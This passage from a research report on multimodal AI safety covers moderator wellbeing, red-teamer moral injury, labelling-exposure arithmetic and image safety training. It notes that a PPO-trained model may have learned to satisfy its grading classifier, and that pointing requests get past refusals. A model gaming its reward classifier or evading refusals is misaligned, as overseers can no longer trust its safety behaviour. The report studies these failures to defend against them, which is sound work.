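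About 29% of the reviewers were exposed daily to content they found distressing. They scored 4.5 points higher on distress than people exposed weekly or monthly (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 8.4), and 4.7 points higher than people exposed less often. Secondary trauma (trauma symptoms from contact with other people's suffering) followed the same pattern. Because people with weekly or monthly exposure scored almost the same as people with less, the pattern looks more like a step up at daily exposure than a dose–response effect, as Spence and DeMarco call it.

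A survey taken at one time can't establish that the images caused the distress. The question was about content that reviewers *found* distressing, and somebody who is already depressed may find more of the same queue distressing. Reviewers who see such content daily may also have harsher targets or worse shifts. The survey could also understate the harm, because the average reviewer had been in the job for 21 months and the people it had harmed most may already have left. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to measure people's distress before they start and keep following those who quit.

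The same caution applies to the company's wellbeing services. Reviewers who used them had less secondary trauma than other reviewers, but did not differ significantly in general distress or wellbeing. The comparison could hide a real benefit if people in trouble are the most likely to seek help, and 61% said the services made them feel heard or valued, while 40% said their mental health had improved. About three in ten reviewers worried about confidentiality, and they were considerably more distressed. Distress may make people trust their employer less, but whatever the cause, an employer can address this worry cheaply by denying managers access to counselling records and telling staff that it does so.

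Unexpectedly, half of the 89 reviewers who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved. Spence and DeMarco suggest this may be because the company had designed a wellbeing service specifically for moderators. Working conditions may therefore matter a good deal, as well as the images themselves.

### Does it help to blur an image or turn it grey?

Removing colour from images and blurring them ought to help moderators, because colour makes people react more strongly to a picture and blur hides wounds and faces. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two experiments. Participants recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks, learned rules modelled on Facebook's and then judged 32 images, 24 of which showed disturbing subjects such as dead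 bodies, torture and cruelty to animals.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 309 people to see plain, grey or blurred versions of the images. Participants rated their mood and anxiety before and after the task. They then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind involuntarily. Such intrusive memories are a common symptom of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

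The task made all three groups feel worse by about the same amount. For mood and anxiety, the data were roughly 17 to 25 times more likely if the format made no difference than if it did. For intrusive memories, the ratio was about 10. The blur group reported 1.4 times as many intrusive memories as the plain group, but this may be chance (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 2.12). People who saw blurred images said they had put a lot of effort into imagining the missing details, which might explain why hiding them did so little. The researchers had designed the experiment to detect a small-to-medium effect, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

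Working reviewers choose their own settings, and having a choice might help by giving them a sense of control, so in the second experiment 365 people chose their own format. Plain images were chosen by 255 people, about half of whom wanted to be sure of judging accurately, while 59 chose grey and 51 chose blur. Positive mood fell and anxiety rose about equally whatever people chose, and the number of intrusive memories was similar (8.8 with grey or blur, 9.2 with plain images). Negative mood rose slightly less among people who chose grey or blur, but this difference could also be due to chance. People who chose grey or blur found their intrusive memories more distressing, probably because sensitive people were more likely to avoid the plain images.

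Two-thirds of those who chose grey and half of those who chose blur nevertheless said it had softened the images. A company that only asked its reviewers whether the tool worked would have received a favourable answer.

These experiments have obvious limits. Only about 6% of the participants had ever moderated anything, and each session had only 32 images, whereas moderators judge 700 to 2,000 items a day by one estimate the researchers cite. The experiments also provide little evidence about accuracy. Participants spotted about 13.5 of the 14 clearest violations in every format, but the researchers had selected images that people could still recognise when blurred.

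Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, had more encouraging results with blur that people could undo. They tested designs that Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018) had proposed in *But Who Protects the Moderators?* Each participant, also from Mechanical Turk, classified nine images as sexual, graphic or safe. Some saw unblurred images and some saw a fixed blur. Others saw a strong blur that they could reduce with a slider, or clear from a small area by clicking or hovering over it.

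| Design | Accuracy compared with plain images | Agreed they "would feel emotionally drained from this work" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain images | – | 40% |
| Fixed medium blur | 12 points lower | 30% |
| Fixed strong blur | 27 points lower | 19% |
| Slider | 5 points lower (not significant) | 36% |
| Click to reveal | 2 points lower (not significant) | 51% |
| Hover to reveal | No difference | 18% |

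Das and colleagues recommend the hover design, which significantly reduced emotional exhaustion overall without reducing accuracy. The slider significantly raised positive mood, but neither design significantly improved both. The study compared five blurred designs on six measures of wellbeing, so one or two significant differences could easily arise by chance. The exhaustion measure was also hypothetical. Participants saw only nine images, too few to cause burnout, so they had to guess how they would feel if they did this for a living.

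Only one of these studies, from Google, used working reviewers. In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan changed the images in live review queues in 2019. As Lewitzka and colleagues describe it, 76 reviewers worked with ordinary images for two weeks and then greyscale images for two weeks, while 37 others switched from ordinary images to blurred ones. Positive mood rose with greyscale and fell with blurring. Negative mood did not change significantly with either, and reviewers complained that the blurring was frustrating.

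Reviewers could remove that blur by hovering the mouse over the image, so working reviewers disliked something close to the design that Das and colleagues recommend, although Google's version revealed the whole picture and the other only a small area. The improvement with grey is also weak evidence. Every reviewer saw the ordinary images first, so an easier fortnight of work, or the belief that grey would help, could have produced the same result.

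Lewitzka and colleagues describe the Google blur result inconsistently. In their introduction and general discussion, they write that blurring lowered positive mood, but in discussing their first experiment, they write that it *increased* positive mood. Anyone who relied on that one sentence could choose blurring for a benefit that the Google reviewers did not have.

Other alterations may work better. *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* tested six techniques for video moderators, in one online experiment and two controlled studies. Making the video look like a cartoon and mixing in pleasant videos both significantly reduced negative emotions.

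On this evidence, greyscale is a reasonable option to offer annotators, since it's easy to provide and people seem to like it. A strong fixed blur is a poor choice for labelling because it causes too many errors. Neither tool justifies showing people more distressing images on the assumption that it protects them.

### Resilience training and breaks

Employers also try to help reviewers cope with what they see. TaskUs, an outsourcing company, gives its reviewers resilience training during paid working time, with exercises such as role play and ways of calming the nervous system. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 reviewers who took part. The researchers all worked for TaskUs, so the company was testing its own programme.

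The surveys ran for 18 months, and the researchers grouped the answers by how long each person had been in the job. Secondary traumatic stress averaged 21.1 in the first three months and 21.2 after 11 to 16 months, on a scale from 10 to 50. Burnout rose by about 1.2 points on a similar scale, and satisfaction from helping others fell by about 1.6. Resilience, which the training is meant to build, fell by 0.9 on a 40-point scale. These changes were small but statistically significant.

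Savio and colleagues see the steady level of traumatic stress as a sign that the programme may protect people. It may, but they had no control group to show what would have happened without it. TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological traits before hiring them, which could have kept scores steady by itself. The researchers argue that it would be unethical to deny some reviewers support for an experiment. That is a fair objection to a group with no support, but it doesn't rule out comparing two programmes, as they suggest themselves, or starting different teams on a new programme at different dates.

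Only 131 of the 311 people answered the third survey. The researchers could not tell whether the other 180 had left, had ignored the survey or had joined too late to take it. Judging by the published averages, those 180 appear to have been doing worse already at the second survey, with an average burnout score of 19.4 compared with 17.7 for the 131 who remained. The final results therefore describe a group that had been coping better than average.

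The evidence that stress stayed stable is even weaker. Average perceived stress rose from 12.0 at the first time point to 13.8 at the second and 15.1 at the third, moving from the scale's low range into its moderate range. The researchers added this questionnaire late, so the averages come from partly different people, and nobody answered it at both the first and last time points.

Making breaks more pleasant doesn't seem to be enough either. In *Awe versus aww*, Cook, Cai and Wohn had more than 300 experienced moderators judge 200 invented text posts and showed them pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during breaks. The pictures helped little. The longer people had worked as moderators, the worse the task made them feel, and the researchers think this accumulated strain cancelled out most of the pictures' effect. If so, a developer needs to limit exposure early, before strain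 builds up.

### The moderators' lawsuits

Moderators in the United States also sued Facebook, alleging that it had failed to protect them from psychological injury. The company settled the case in 2020 for $52 million, but the settlement did not establish whether the images caused the injuries. Spence and DeMarco report that in one case, a Spanish court found that work had caused a moderator's mental illness.

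The Kenyan cases also raise the question of who is responsible when one company writes the rules and another employs the staff. *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports that Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company, supplied most of Facebook's moderation for Africa from Nairobi. Former moderators say the job left them with lasting psychological harm. Meta never formally employed them, but in September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that they could sue Meta in Kenya.

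In one suit, 30 former moderators are asking for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, or 120 million each, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. One of them accuses Meta and Sama's Kenyan company of abuse, intimidation and dismissing people who did not conform. Nabiswa's *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* reports that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for their working conditions.

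The dispute was still going on in November 2026. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that the Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation separate from Meta's Oversight Board, was calling for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. The Lab argues that workers now end up pursuing a contractor and cannot hold the company that benefits from their work accountable.

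Outsourced jobs can also disappear quickly. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) describes redundancies that followed the loss of one client. Symptoms of secondary trauma may take time to appear, so some workers could fall ill after their employer's counselling has ended. A developer that outsources its labelling could include a contract term that provides care for workers after the contract ends.

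AI developers already use some of the content moderation workforce. Hellerstein's report covers Nairobi workers who moderated content for ChatGPT as well as for Meta and TikTok.

### Labelling for a model and attacking it

People who label images for an AI developer see much the same material as platform reviewers. Das and colleagues cite a report from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language datasets, that even labelling ordinary news articles gave some annotators nightmares.

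Labelling images for a model differs from moderating a platform in two ways that affect exposure. First, a safety dataset usually contains a much higher share of harmful material than a platform does, because the developer wants enough examples to train on. In ModerationBench, the benchmark of Bluesky posts described earlier, about 30% of all posts were harmful, compared with under 3% of the randomly chosen ones. An annotator may therefore see fewer harmless pictures between harmful ones. Second, labelling is seldom urgent, whereas a harmful post may stay up if a platform reviewer stops for the day. A developer can therefore limit how many distressing images each person sees per day much more easily than a platform can.

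Red-teamers instead attack a model to find out which harmful answers it will give, so that the developer can prevent them. A red-teamer thinks of a harmful request, often while playing the part of a malicious user, tries it, studies the answer, writes it up and starts again. If the model can generate images, the answer may be a new and disturbing picture.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) argues that red-teamers risk a harm that moderators mostly escape, because red-teamers help to create the material. This harm is moral injury, the guilt and shame that people can feel after acting against their deepest beliefs, even for a good reason. For example, someone testing whether a model will write racist propaganda may have to learn white supremacists' coded language and use it convincingly.

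Some direct evidence comes from *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), which studied moderators, data labellers and red-teamers together through a survey, interviews and workshops. Pendse and colleagues report from that study that red-teamers described poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant watchfulness, and that the better they were at the job, the worse they felt about themselves. But only 9 of the 67 survey respondents did any red-teaming, and 25 did more than one kind of work, so it would be difficult to trace a symptom to one kind of work.

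The rest of the argument is by analogy. American veterans who killed people in war have more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even when researchers account for how much violence each had seen. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants who gave electric shocks to a virtual woman showed bodily signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The reaction was weaker when they could only read her words than when they could see and hear her, so red-teaming with images might be harder on people than red-teaming with text.

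I find the virtual-reality comparison more persuasive than the one with war.

Unlike the veterans, who had killed real people, red-teamers harm nobody and are trying to prevent harm. Not all red-teamers suffer. Pendse and colleagues note that participants in a study by the AI company Anthropic felt positive about their red-teaming tasks. The hazard is plausible, but nobody has measured how common it is.

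Image filters are unlikely to help red-teamers much, since part of the strain comes from inventing the request. Pendse and colleagues look instead to actors, who use routines to step out of a violent role. A red-teamer could attack the model from a separate computer profile, then talk with colleagues about how it felt as well as what worked. Confidentiality agreements usually cover the weaknesses red-teamers find, but may leave them free to discuss their feelings, even with people at other companies. Managers could also rotate staff between red-teaming and ordinary security work. These suggestions are sensible, but they come from other professions and still need testing on red-teamers.

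### Showing people fewer images

The most direct protection is to have people look at fewer distressing images. A developer can often do this by asking for fewer labels. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images, 3,000 of them (30%) are distressing, and three people label each image. Labelers will look at distressing images 9,000 times in total.

Now suppose one person labels every image, and two more people label only the disputed 20%. If the distressing images are disputed as often as the rest, the first round takes 3,000 viewings and the second takes 1,200 (600 images, two people each). The total is 4,200, a cut of 53%.

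A single label per image can't reveal disagreement, so the developer needs another way to identify doubtful images, such as a classifier whose output can be compared with the annotator's label. If the developer uses a second person instead, as in ModerationBench, two people see all 3,000 distressing images and a third sees the 600 in dispute. That makes 6,600 viewings, 27% fewer than if three people saw every image.

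How much label quality drops depends on how well the doubtful images are chosen. If each label is either right or wrong and annotators make mistakes independently, two people who each mislabel about 11.3% of images would disagree on 20% of them. A majority vote of three such people would be wrong on about 3.5%.

| Method | Distressing viewings | Wrong labels among the 3,000 distressing images |
|---|---|---|
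| Three people label every image | 9,000 | 106 |
| Two people label every image, a third settles disputes | 6,600 | 106 |
| One person labels every image, software selects 20% for two more | 4,200 | 106 to 292 |
| One person labels every image | 3,000 | 338 |

Bringing in a third person only when the first two disagree doesn't reduce accuracy, since a third vote can't overturn two that agree. A classifier that chooses which images need further review could work just as well if it is as accurate as a person and makes different mistakes. If it chooses no better than at random, nearly three times as many labels will be wrong. Real classifiers probably fall somewhere in between. They may also make the same mistakes as people, particularly if they were trained on earlier labels by the same annotators.

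Collecting fewer labels also hides disagreement. If only one person has seen an image, the developer can't tell whether annotators from another country would have judged it differently. Sending a random 5% of the 2,400 undisputed distressing images to a second person would recover some of this information and show roughly how many mistakes the software is missing, while adding only 120 viewings.

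The saving protects annotators only if their daily load also falls. Ten people who share 9,000 viewings at 100 a day each finish in nine days. With 4,200 viewings at the same pace, they finish in just over four days, but each day is as bad as before. If they spread the 4,200 viewings over nine days, each person sees about 47 distressing images a day. The developer could instead limit such images to one or two days a week, since the extra distress in Spence and DeMarco's survey was among people exposed daily. Nobody has yet tested whether a few heavy days are easier to bear than many light ones.

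## Training the model on images

*Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that safety training on text does not carry over to images when developers connect an image encoder to a language model in the usual ways. If it did, developers could spare annotators much of their exposure to disturbing images, since nobody has to look at a wound to label a written request. That would also save work, because safety examples combining text with images take far more human effort to collect than text alone, according to the paper.

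### How a picture can get past text training

Training a language model to refuse harmful text makes refusal the most likely response to the vectors that harmful words produce. The developer then adds an image encoder and a connector, and trains the combined model on captioned pictures and ordinary questions about them. This training rewards accurate descriptions, which the model can give even if the connector doesn't turn a picture of a weapon into vectors that closely resemble those of a written request about the weapon. The model may therefore name everything in the picture correctly and still not refuse.

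*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. A model's "refusal direction" is the average difference between its internal vectors for requests it refuses and those for requests it answers. In the study, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) shifted the vectors for harmful requests towards each model's refusal direction, while those for harmless requests stayed near the harmless average. But any training that produced more refusals might move the vectors in the same way, so the result doesn't prove that the vectors were the original cause.

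Refusal also depends on the kind of answer the user wants. The same study tested models on 15,401 harmful items, each posed both as a question to answer in words and as a request to point to something in the picture, known as grounding. Models refused far less often when asked to point. In a hypothetical example, a model might decline to say which of two men looks like a thief, but mark one of them when asked to point. About 95% of the items concerned social bias, so an average over all of them would be a poor measure of how models handle physical danger.

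*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that refusals vary with how an image is attached to a request and with image properties unrelated to the harm.

### Seeing a danger and judging it

A model may approve a harmful picture because it fails to recognize the content, or because it recognizes the content but misjudges whether it is safe. Qu, Backes and Zhang (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts*, tested for these two failures separately. They listed 75 unsafe concepts, such as the swastika, sexual harassment and assault, and searched an existing collection of harmful images for the 50 closest matches to each. Three annotators checked whether each picture clearly showed its concept, which left 1,567 of the 3,750 pictures. Their agreement was moderate to high (a multi-annotator kappa of 0.68).

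To test recognition, the researchers asked eight models which of four concepts each picture showed. Five models chose correctly 90 to 97% of the time, and the other three 45 to 61%. These figures exclude the one-third of all responses in which a model chose none of the options, often because it refused.

To test judgement, the researchers asked five general questions, such as whether the picture was safe to view on social media. They also asked the same questions with a blank image and the concept described in words, such as whether an image that shows sexual harassment is safe to view there. The models classified 81 to 95% of the concepts as unsafe in words, but only 14 to 70% of the pictures. LLaVA-7B, a small open model, recognised 93% of the concepts in pictures but classified only 37% of the pictures as unsafe. Several models often missed conspiracy theories and workplace harassment,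 where the objects in the picture may look ordinary.

The researchers then gave three models more context. For a Confederate flag, a promotional social media post was a risky use and a documentary about extremist symbols was an acceptable one. The table gives the share of correct judgements for pictures, then for words.

| Model | General question | Risky use | Acceptable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 0.37 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.26 / 0.07 |
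| InternLM | 0.42 / 0.93 | 0.91 / 1.00 | 0.40 / 0.39 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.52 / 0.85 | 0.88 / 0.98 | 0.33 / 0.33 |

The last column makes the high scores for words less impressive. LLaVA rejected more than nine in ten of the written concepts even when the use was acceptable, so it seems to have reacted largely to alarming words. The written questions also name the harm, such as "sexual harassment", which a model would otherwise have to infer from a picture of a man's hand on a colleague's shoulder. A fairer comparison would describe the picture in neutral words, and the gap would probably be smaller.

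### Is text-only safety training enough?

The best evidence in favour is in the same table. When the question named a risky use, LLaVA judged 95% of the pictures correctly, almost as many as when they were described in words. A model evidently can apply what it learns from text to pictures, at least when the question points to the danger. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* also treats the weakness as a problem of transfer. If developers could make a picture and its description produce similar vectors, the text training might cover both, and they would need few harmful pictures for training.

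Models refuse less when part of a harmful request is a picture. *Text2VLM* (2025) converted five text-only safety tests into a form that combines text and images, and ran both forms on models from two open families, LLaVA and VILA. Refusals fell with the combined form, most clearly on a test of medical safety. On the other tests, the models already refused poorly in plain text, so their refusal rates had little room to fall. A developer should therefore test a model's refusals in plain text first, because if they are already poor, image training may not be the most urgent fix.

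Most of these results come from small or old models, and current commercial models may do better. But the low refusal rates for pointing date from October 2026 and appeared across models and kinds of harm. Models seem to need text training first, with some image examples added.

### Supervised examples

Developers mainly use three methods to train on such examples. The table shows one example for each.

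| Method | Image | Question | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples | A Confederate flag | "Is this safe for social media?" | "No. This is the Confederate flag, which many people associate with slavery and white supremacy." | "Yes. It is the national flag of the United States." |
| Preference pairs | A wounded man in a street | "What did this to him?" | "These look like blast injuries. If he is still there, press on the bleeding and call an ambulance." | "I can't discuss violent images." |
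| Reward | A person at a laptop that displays "You Loser" | "Could this be shown to a general audience?" | "No. The message on the screen is bullying." | "Yes. It shows someone using a laptop." |

The bad answers about the flag and the laptop paraphrase mistakes that LLaVA-7B made in Qu and colleagues' tests. The other answers are invented.

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model to bring the probability it gives each token of the good answer closer to 1. It does not use the bad answer. The method is simple, but the model copies the style of the answers along with the judgement. If every harmful picture in the training set comes with the same short refusal, the model may learn to give that refusal whenever a picture looks alarming.

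Zong and colleagues introduced VLGuard, an early dataset for this method, in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024). It paired images and instructions with safe answers, and later researchers have mostly tried to improve the answers. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) introduced a new version, VLGuard-R, and a second dataset that pairs each question with two images. Under the paper's instructions, answers should explain why the image is harmful and then give a safe response instead of a flat rejection.

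This should make the answers more useful, but the instructions describe every question as harmful before the labelling starts. If the original dataset mislabelled a harmless question, the new answer would probably explain at length why the question was dangerous.

*SafeCoT* (2025) also trains models to give a reason before they refuse, which reduced over-refusal even with limited training data. Giving a reason may help because it ties the refusal to something specific in the request. An annotator can tell that "the user wants to hurt this man" is a reason to refuse and that "there is blood in the picture" is not.

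*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* tried to prevent over-refusal by collecting the model's own answers to harmless requests before the safety training and mixing them into the training data, to preserve its normal behaviour. The trained models refused more harmful requests, both for answering and for pointing, and the improvement extended to Asimov-2.0, a set of dangerous situations from a domain outside the training data. They could still point accurately, and over-refusal remained limited. However, each harmless test set had only 300 requests, so if a model wrongly refused 5% of one set, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 2.5% to 7.5%. Asimov-2.0 is even smaller, with 164 items.

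### Pairs of answers

Preference training uses both answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common version, the developer keeps a frozen copy of the model and measures how far training has changed the probability of each answer:

margin = log(good answer now ÷ before) − log(bad answer now ÷ before)

Training increases this margin. If the good answer about the wounded man becomes twice as likely and the flat refusal half as likely, the margin is 0.69 + 0.69, or about 1.39. This method is well suited to reducing over-refusal because the developer can use an unnecessary refusal as the bad answer.

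DPO can increase the margin even while making the good answer less likely. If the good answer becomes half as likely and the bad one an eighth as likely, the margin is also 1.39 (−0.69 + 2.08). The training then counts as a success, although the model has become less likely to give either answer and may instead give one that nobody checked.

Something similar may have happened when Qu and colleagues trained LLaVA-7B with DPO. For each image, they paired a fixed sentence stating the correct verdict with one stating the opposite. LLaVA doesn't normally produce such sentences, so the training could change their probabilities without improving the answers it generates on its own. The share of harmful test images it classified as safe rose from 49% before training to 69% afterwards.

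### Rewards

With reinforcement learning, nobody has to write the answers. Qu and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeats three steps:

1. The model answers a batch of questions about harmful and harmless pictures.
2. A small text classifier reads each answer and estimates whether it calls the picture safe or unsafe. The program compares this with the correct label and gives the answer a reward.
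3. The training adjusts the model to make well-rewarded answers more likely.

The main part of the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. For a harmful picture, if the classifier is 90% sure that the answer calls it unsafe, this part is log 0.9, or −0.11. If the classifier is only 10% sure, it is log 0.1, or −2.30.

A model could earn nearly the highest reward by answering every question about a harmful picture with just "No", so the researchers added a bonus for longer answers. They also added a term that encourages varied answers and a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The length bonus could reward padding as well as explanation, but human raters scored a sample of the answers 4.7 out of 5 for informativeness, up from 4.3 before training.

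*SafeGRPO* (2025) used two rewards, one for correctly identifying what is unsafe and one for responding appropriately. Removing either reward noticeably lowered safety scores on every benchmark. A developer whose annotators have labelled the image, the text and the pair separately could use those labels for the first kind of reward.

### How the methods compared

Qu and colleagues trained LLaVA-7B in all three ways and tested it on 690 images, half of them harmful. They also measured its general ability and its accuracy on SMID, a separate collection of morally good and bad images.

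| LLaVA-7B | Harmful images called safe | Harmless images called unsafe | General ability (0 to 1) | Accuracy on SMID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0% | 3.8% | 0.71 | 67% |
| Supervised examples | 2.6% | 2.0% | 0.56 | 63% |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 68.7% | 1.7% | 0.66 | 59% |
| Reward (PPO) | 11.6% | 7.8% | 0.69 | 72% |

The model made the fewest mistakes on harmful images after supervised training, which also reduced its mistakes on harmless ones. But its accuracy on SMID fell, and it lost much of its general ability. The researchers prefer PPO, the only method that improved accuracy on SMID. PPO reduced the model's general ability only slightly.

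The comparison is somewhat biased towards PPO. The supervised and DPO models learned from fixed sentences because GPT-4V, which might have written better ones, often refused to discuss the pictures. Varied, well-written answers might have prevented much of the damage. The classifier that rewarded PPO also judged the test answers, so the PPO model could have learned to satisfy the classifier. This is less of a worry because human raters scored the soundness of PPO's answers at 4.7 out of 5, up from 3.2.

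PPO also roughly doubled the share of harmless images that the model called unsafe. This is only a proxy for over-refusal, since a model can call a picture unsuitable for social media and still answer questions about it. But the harmless images came from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs of everyday objects and animals, and a model that wrongly flags 8% of those may do worse on medical pictures or war photography. If a platform used the trained model to check 100,000 uploads, of which 200 broke the rules, it would catch 177 of the 200 and wrongly flag about 7,800 others. Its precision would be 2.2%, down from 2.6% before training, although it would catch 75 more harmful images.

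### Choosing the pictures

ImageNet was a convenient source of harmless pictures, but they were easy to tell apart from harmful ones. A model can distinguish a Nazi rally from a teapot without learning what makes the rally harmful. A better training set would also include harmless pictures that resemble harmful ones, such as a swastika on a Hindu wedding invitation or a Nazi flag in a museum case. Without them, the model may treat any picture containing the symbol as harmful.

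The developer can also pair the same picture with different requests. "What year was this taken?" and "Write a slogan to go with this" call for different responses to the same photograph of a rally. If the training set contains both, the model can't respond correctly to both based on the picture alone.

Examples of rare harms are harder to collect. If one upload in 100,000 shows a particular harm, a developer would need about 5 million random uploads to find 50 examples. Developers therefore search for them, as Qu and colleagues did with CLIP, a model that represents pictures and phrases as vectors that can be compared. Their annotators accepted 42% of the pictures the search returned, leaving between 1 and 50 for each concept they searched for. A concept with only one picture can't appear in both the training set and the test set.

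A search also tends to return typical pictures, because it finds those that CLIP already associates with the phrase. It often misses unusual pictures, which a model is most likely to miss too. Developers can find some of these by collecting the pictures that their own model got wrong in testing. But general training data may contain few harmful pictures, because the people who publish large image collections often remove them. Qu and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the gap between pictures and words.

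AI-generated pictures could fill some of the gaps without requiring a real person to be hurt or photographed without consent. But a model trained on them may learn to recognise generated pictures instead of harm. In Qu and colleagues' training set, the harmless pictures were photographs, while the harmful ones came from a collection that drew partly on Lexica, a search site for AI-generated images. The supervised model may have done poorly on SMID because it learned this shortcut, although the fixed answers may also explain the result. Developers can guard against the problem by using the same mix of photographs and generated pictures for harmful and harmless examples, and by testing the model on photographs alone.

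### Images that nobody may collect

None of this is possible for child sexual abuse. According to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), it is already illegal in the UK to create, possess or distribute images of such abuse, including images made with AI. A developer therefore can't collect or generate them for training, and can only train the model on written requests and block known images using hash lists from child protection organisations. The weak transfer from text to pictures is particularly serious here, because the developer can't fix it with image examples and hash lists don't contain new images.

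Researchers have nevertheless collected such images by accident. LAION-5B is a public collection of billions of images used to train popular image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* describes an audit that searched it for known abuse images, mainly with PhotoDNA and other hashing tools. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, which is mainly about a second audit, reports that the first found more than a thousand such images. The Stanford researchers reported the web addresses to child protection organisations in the United States and Canada so that the source material could be removed.

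That second audit examined NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build nudity detectors. The Centre, which helped validate the Stanford findings, used image matching and manual review to find nearly 680 images known or suspected to show the abuse or exploitation of minors, or other harmful material involving them. More than 120 of these images showed identified or known victims.

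This is about one image in a thousand, a far higher proportion than the LAION-5B audit found. Both counts are minimums, since hash matching detects only known images and the Centre did not search NudeNet for abuse material it had not already identified.

NudeNet had been available for download since June 2019, and the Centre found more than 250 academic works that cited or used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 works it reviewed, 13 had used the images themselves and 29 had relied on the trained classifier or model. Some researchers who wanted to make platforms safer had therefore probably downloaded illegal images without knowing it. The Centre recommends that people who distribute or use such datasets take steps to keep abuse images out, if necessary with the help of an organisation that can verify them. It also recommends that university ethics boards ask where the data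 came from.

### Authorised testing in the United Kingdom

The same laws make it hard to check whether a model's safeguards work. A tester who gets an image generator to produce an abuse image commits an offence. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, gave this as the government's reason for changing the law. He wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies were legally blocked from such testing or faced significant legal risk, so developers could not identify when their safeguards failed.

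Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence against charges involving child sexual abuse images, extreme pornography, and intimate images of adults made or shared without consent. The defence can also cover possession of written guidance on abusing children, which matters for models that answer only in text.

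The government must make regulations before anyone can be authorised under the section, and the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* indicates that Parliament must approve them. The government does not appear to have made any yet. Until it makes them, this part of the Act does not protect a company that runs such a test.

The government's plan, announced in November 2025, was to let both technology companies and child safety charities test models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. Some campaigners argued that more was needed. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that a group of experts in AI and child safety would oversee the work. The group's tasks would include preventing leaks of illegal material and supporting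 the researchers, who could find the testing distressing.

The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence was not yet in force in August 2026. According to the factsheet, it targets people who optimise models for abuse, not developers whose models other people misuse.

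Even with regulations in place, the testing defence would be narrow. It covers tests of whether a system was made to create prohibited material or could help to create it. It does not obviously cover tests of whether a vision-language model recognises an existing abuse image that a user uploads, and it does not cover collecting abuse images to train a model.

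## Choosing filters and setting their thresholds

A model still makes mistakes after safety training on images. LLaVA-7B, for example, classified about 12% of harmful test images as safe even after PPO training. Developers therefore also put filters around the model. Hash banks, classifiers and guard models each miss different things, so the choice among them depends on what the developer needs to find.

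### What each filter can find

A hash bank finds only copies of pictures that somebody has already judged, but it takes little compute to run, and a developer can use one to screen for child abuse images without holding the images.

Classifiers can flag new pictures, but only of the kinds they learned from labelled examples. In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested eight classifiers and a Microsoft moderation service on six collections of harmful images. The table shows the share of images that some of these tools identified correctly in four of the collections, with the researchers' own guard model, also called SafeVision, for comparison.

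| System | Sexual images | Weapons | Violence | Cigarettes | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| A violence detector | 0 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.03 |
| A weapon detector | 0 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Microsoft's Azure service | 0.88 | 0 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.21 |
| SafeVision | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

A nudity detector has no category for a gun, so the zeros don't mean that the classifiers are faulty. They suggest that the collections contained only harmful pictures, because a system that flagged nothing would have been right about any harmless ones. If so, a system that flagged everything would have scored 1.00, and the scores don't measure false alarms.

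Some commercial services cover several kinds of harm, but only those on a fixed list. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced a free service that scores pictures, with or without text, in six categories: violence, graphic violence, sexual content and three kinds of self-harm content. At launch, it checked for its other categories, including hate and sexual content involving minors, only in text. A racist cartoon with no words would therefore have received no score for hate.

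A guard model is usually a vision-language model trained to check pictures and text against a written policy. In principle, a medical website and a children's app could use the same guard model with different policies, and either could change its rules by editing a few sentences.

### How a guard model works

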